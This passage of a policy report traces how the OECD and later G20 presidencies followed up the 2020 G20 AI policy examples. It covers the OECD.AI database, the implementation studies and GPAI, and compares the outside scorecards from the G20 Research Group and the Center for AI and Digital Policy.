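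Some of this growth probably comes from wider collection rather than new policies, so the totals are a poor measure of how fast governments are acting. The totals also include old programmes. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, an outside review of the entries, found that Belgium had listed a research programme begun in 1986 and Australia one from 1991. The 2020 survey had the same problem on a smaller scale.

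A live database is also harder to use as historical evidence. The text of the background report is fixed, including its errors, so anyone can check how the OECD described a country's policies in 2020. An OECD.AI entry shows the current text and the date of the last update. The OECD asks people who cite the database to give the date they consulted it.

The AI Policy Toolkit is probably the closest current equivalent to the 2020 examples. An official answers questions about existing policies in up to six areas based on the OECD AI Principles, spending about 15 to 30 minutes on each area. The software, which uses OpenAI's models, then retrieves examples of what other countries have done and lets the official check each summary against the original document. The ministers' annex gave readers no way to find actual policies of the types it described. The OECD does not use the Toolkit to rank countries.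 It acknowledges that its collection may have too few relevant examples for some priorities, particularly from lower-income and non-OECD countries.

OECD.AI is now tied to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that supports research and practical projects on responsible AI. GPAI grew out of work in the G7, a smaller forum of rich democracies, and began in June 2020. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020) lists 15 founding members, 12 of which also belonged to the G20. Saudi Arabia, China, Russia and Brazil were among the G20 members outside GPAI.

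In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI under the GPAI name, according to a copy of OECD.AI's home page on Longterm Wiki. The partnership has since grown to 46 countries, most recently adding Malta and Saudi Arabia, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Saudi Arabia, which requested the 2020 examples, now belongs to the body that oversees the OECD's AI work, but China and Russia still do not.

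### The OECD's implementation studies

The OECD began a separate series of studies rather than update the background report. The first study, Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata's *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (2021), describes itself as the first report on how governments were implementing the five policy recommendations. It drew on the OECD.AI database and on an expert group's discussions of 24 national case studies, most of them presented by the officials and researchers involved.

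Galindo-Romero and colleagues organised the study by stage of policy-making, from design through implementation to monitoring. They found that many countries were setting up national AI offices to co-ordinate work across ministries, and that governments were increasingly prioritising data sharing and computing power. An official who has to carry out a strategy would find this more useful than a list of strategies. But the study was about the policy recommendations, so it can't show whether the 2020 gap on safety and accountability persisted.

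The next study, *The State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles Four Years On* (2023), covered all ten principles again. Using initiatives that countries had reported by May 2023, the OECD gave policy examples for each, including safety and accountability, which had no examples of their own in 2020.

The 2024 report to the OECD's council best shows how far the gap had closed. Under accountability, the OECD described new supervisory bodies, including a Spanish AI agency whose statutes the government approved in August 2023 and a Dutch unit for overseeing algorithms. It also pointed to the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act would require. These measures are much closer to the principle than anything governments had put forward mainly for accountability in 2020.

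The evidence on safety is weaker. The OECD's first example is the impact assessment under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is not a new safeguard, since the background report had already listed it under transparency. The OECD also listed laws on self-driving cars in six countries, the kind of sector rule that the 2020 survey could easily have missed. Some examples under other principles were only proposals, including Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

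National strategies still had much the same emphasis as in 2020. According to the OECD, most focused on inclusive growth, human-centred values, research and human capacity. It counted over 300 initiatives for inclusive growth, about 290 for research and 400 for the digital ecosystem, but gave no counts for safety or accountability. The gap in attention to safety and accountability had clearly narrowed by 2024, mostly because of new laws and institutions, but these figures can't show by how much.

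The OECD concluded that "evidence indicates progress" on each of the five values-based principles, but it set no threshold for progress. Some governments, however, told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning these principles into practical measures, and that they also lacked expertise and money. Arrangements for monitoring and evaluating national strategies were "still rare", four years after the OECD had advised governments to plan for evaluation from the start.

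The OECD hardly treats the 2020 exercise as part of this series. When it described earlier reporting, it named the 2021 and 2023 studies but not the background report, although it said it had tracked AI policies since 2020. One likely reason is that the OECD produced the later studies to meet its own duty to monitor its Recommendation, whereas it wrote the background report for the G20.

The OECD's 2024 conclusions concern the 46 countries that had adhered to the Recommendation by December 2023. China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had not, so the most thorough review of the principles left out six of the G20's nineteen countries. The database does include countries outside the 46, which account for about 170 of its 1,020 initiatives.

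### The G20 after the Saudi presidency

In its October 2020 review of the background report, the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested that the G20 ask at its next meeting whether countries had begun to implement the principles on safety and accountability. Italy, which held the presidency in 2021, focused instead on the use of AI by small firms.

Under Italy's presidency, the G20 digital ministers (2021) wrote in their Trieste declaration of 5 August 2021 that they "will build on" the 2020 examples. They also annexed a new list of policy examples on helping start-ups and other small firms adopt AI. Like the 2020 annex, the list describes types of policy without naming countries.

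The Italian list is better organised for someone designing a policy. Each of its five groups starts with a problem facing small firms, such as limited access to data or the high initial cost of AI, then lists policies to address it. For finance, these include public schemes that share risk with private investors and ways for start-ups to borrow against their intellectual property. The list also includes regulatory sandboxes, which the 2020 annex omitted. Ministers "welcome" the Italian list, whereas they only "noted" the 2020 examples.

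The ministers wrote that AI for small firms should be safe, secure and accountable, but none of the five groups is mainly about safety or accountability. In Rome in October, the leaders promised to "advance the implementation" of the principles. In the same passage, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *G20 and Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, they welcomed the examples for small firms but did not mention the 2020 examples.

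The Trieste declaration also turned the Digital Economy Task Force into a working group that meets at least twice a year. This gave digital policy a more regular place in the G20, but each presidency still decides the group's agenda, and the next presidency was not required to update the examples.

In 2022, under Indonesia's presidency, the G20 leaders promised a "human-centric" digital transformation. Their paragraph on digital policy covers connectivity, disinformation, online safety and data flows, but does not mention AI or the principles.

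The G20 returned to AI in 2023, under India's presidency. In their New Delhi declaration, the leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles and promised to share information on uses of AI in the digital economy. The 2020 examples had a similar purpose, but the leaders did not refer to them. The G20 digital ministers (2023), who had met in Bengaluru on 19 August, described their discussions as covering digital innovation and inclusion, skills and security.

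Brazil's presidency in 2024 came closest to repeating the Saudi method. It worked with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, to map AI in the public services of G20 members. Like the Saudi exercise, this gathered information on what members were doing, but it covered a narrower subject and involved a different organisation. The similarity does not show that Brazil drew on the 2020 report. Brazil's main AI themes were sustainable development and inequality. When the digital ministers of the G20 (2024) met in Maceió that September, the first annex they welcomed was about measuring internet connectivity.

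South Africa created a separate task force in 2025 for AI, data governance and innovation. It first met online on 25 and 26 February, and its plans included workshops on data governance and on AI in science. The main result was the AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform meant to improve access to computing power, skilled people and representative data. Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* reports that on 22 November leaders welcomed the initiative, reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles and recalled their commitments from New Delhi and Rio de Janeiro. The summary does not mention the 2020 examples.

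The United States boycotted that summit and took over the presidency on 1 December 2025. The State Department announced three themes: less regulation, affordable and secure energy, and new technologies. The third could include AI, but the United States seems unlikely to press members for more examples of AI safeguards because its first theme is less regulation. The US government scheduled the leaders' summit for 14 and 15 December 2026, near Miami.

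Of the G20 presidencies since 2020, only Italy's clearly built on the examples. India, Brazil and South Africa continued to support or discuss the principles, but that isn't the same as building on the examples, because the principles came earlier and didn't depend on them.

### How outsiders judged the same countries

The Center for AI and Digital Policy reviewed the background report fairly generously. It credited the G20 with a "substantial survey", but warned that such exercises rely heavily on what countries report about themselves and that people may disagree about how to measure progress. In a 2021 letter to the G20, the Center listed the survey among the forum's important contributions on AI. It also asked governments for something more definite, including "red lines" against practices such as social scoring.

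Two outside groups have tried to score countries, which the OECD deliberately avoided. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members keep the promises in leaders' declarations. With a partner institute in Moscow, it assessed the 2021 promise to advance the G20 AI Principles while considering small firms. The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) gives an average score of +0.45, or 73%. The second group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, publishes a country index.

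| | Background report | G20 Research Group | Center for AI and Digital Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of evidence | Governments' own submissions | Public sources, read by outside analysts | Public sources, read by outside researchers |
| Coverage | The G20's 20 members at the time and five guests | The same 20 members | 30 countries in the first edition, including 17 of the G20's nineteen |
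| What counts | Policies that support any of the ten principles | Strong action on the five policy recommendations, with some of it for small firms | Human rights, the rule of law and democratic governance |
| Result | No score | −1, 0 or +1 | A rating, a rank and a tier |

The Research Group's 73% is a converted average score. Ten members scored +1, nine scored 0 and South Africa scored −1, for an average of +0.45, which converts to 73% on a scale where −1 is 0% and +1 is 100%. It does not mean that members had carried out 73% of the principles.

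A score of +1 required "strong" action in all five areas covered by the policy recommendations, including some aimed at small firms. Strong action meant concrete steps backed by, for example, money, legislation or new institutions. This test was stricter than the 2020 survey's, because a plan or statement of intent was not enough. The middle score, 0, covered a very wide range. A member with strong action in one area received the same score as one that had acted in all five but had done nothing specifically for small firms.

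The assessment also covered only the period from 1 November 2021 to 14 October 2022. Canada scored 0, and its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, fell outside the period. Argentina scored +1, and the first actions Dawe and colleagues list for it include general innovation grants and ARS 950 million for 68 "knowledge economy" projects, neither of which has an obvious connection to trustworthy AI. Governments earned credit for recent spending in the right areas but no separate credit for the five values-based principles, so they could score +1 without doing anything new about safety or accountability.

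The Center for AI and Digital Policy's index follows those principles more closely. Its researchers answer a fixed set of questions about each country, including whether it has endorsed and implemented the OECD and G20 principles, whether the public can take part in making AI policy, and whether independent agencies oversee AI. The index does not consider patents, publications, investment or effects on employment, so it leaves out much of what governments submitted in 2020. The first edition also omitted Argentina and South Africa, because it selected countries mainly by the size of their economies.

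The two scorecards can give very different impressions of the same country. The Research Group gave China a score of +1. In the foreword to the first edition of the Center for AI and Digital Policy's index, former Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis cited China's social scoring as a practice that civil society groups wanted to ban. These judgements are compatible, since a government can fund AI research and small firms while using AI in ways that threaten people's rights.

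The Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigns on AI policy, and the questions in its index reflect its views about which safeguards matter. Readers who disagree with those views, for example on facial recognition, may also disagree with the ratings. Volunteers put together the first edition in a few months, and the editor, Marc Rotenberg, expected that they had missed some developments. Later editions have covered more countries, and the Center now rates them on 12 metrics.

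Rotenberg also acknowledged that "endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much." That caution still applies to the 2026 edition, in which Rotenberg reports "remarkable global convergence" on the principles that should govern AI, because governments can agree on principles long before they put them into practice.
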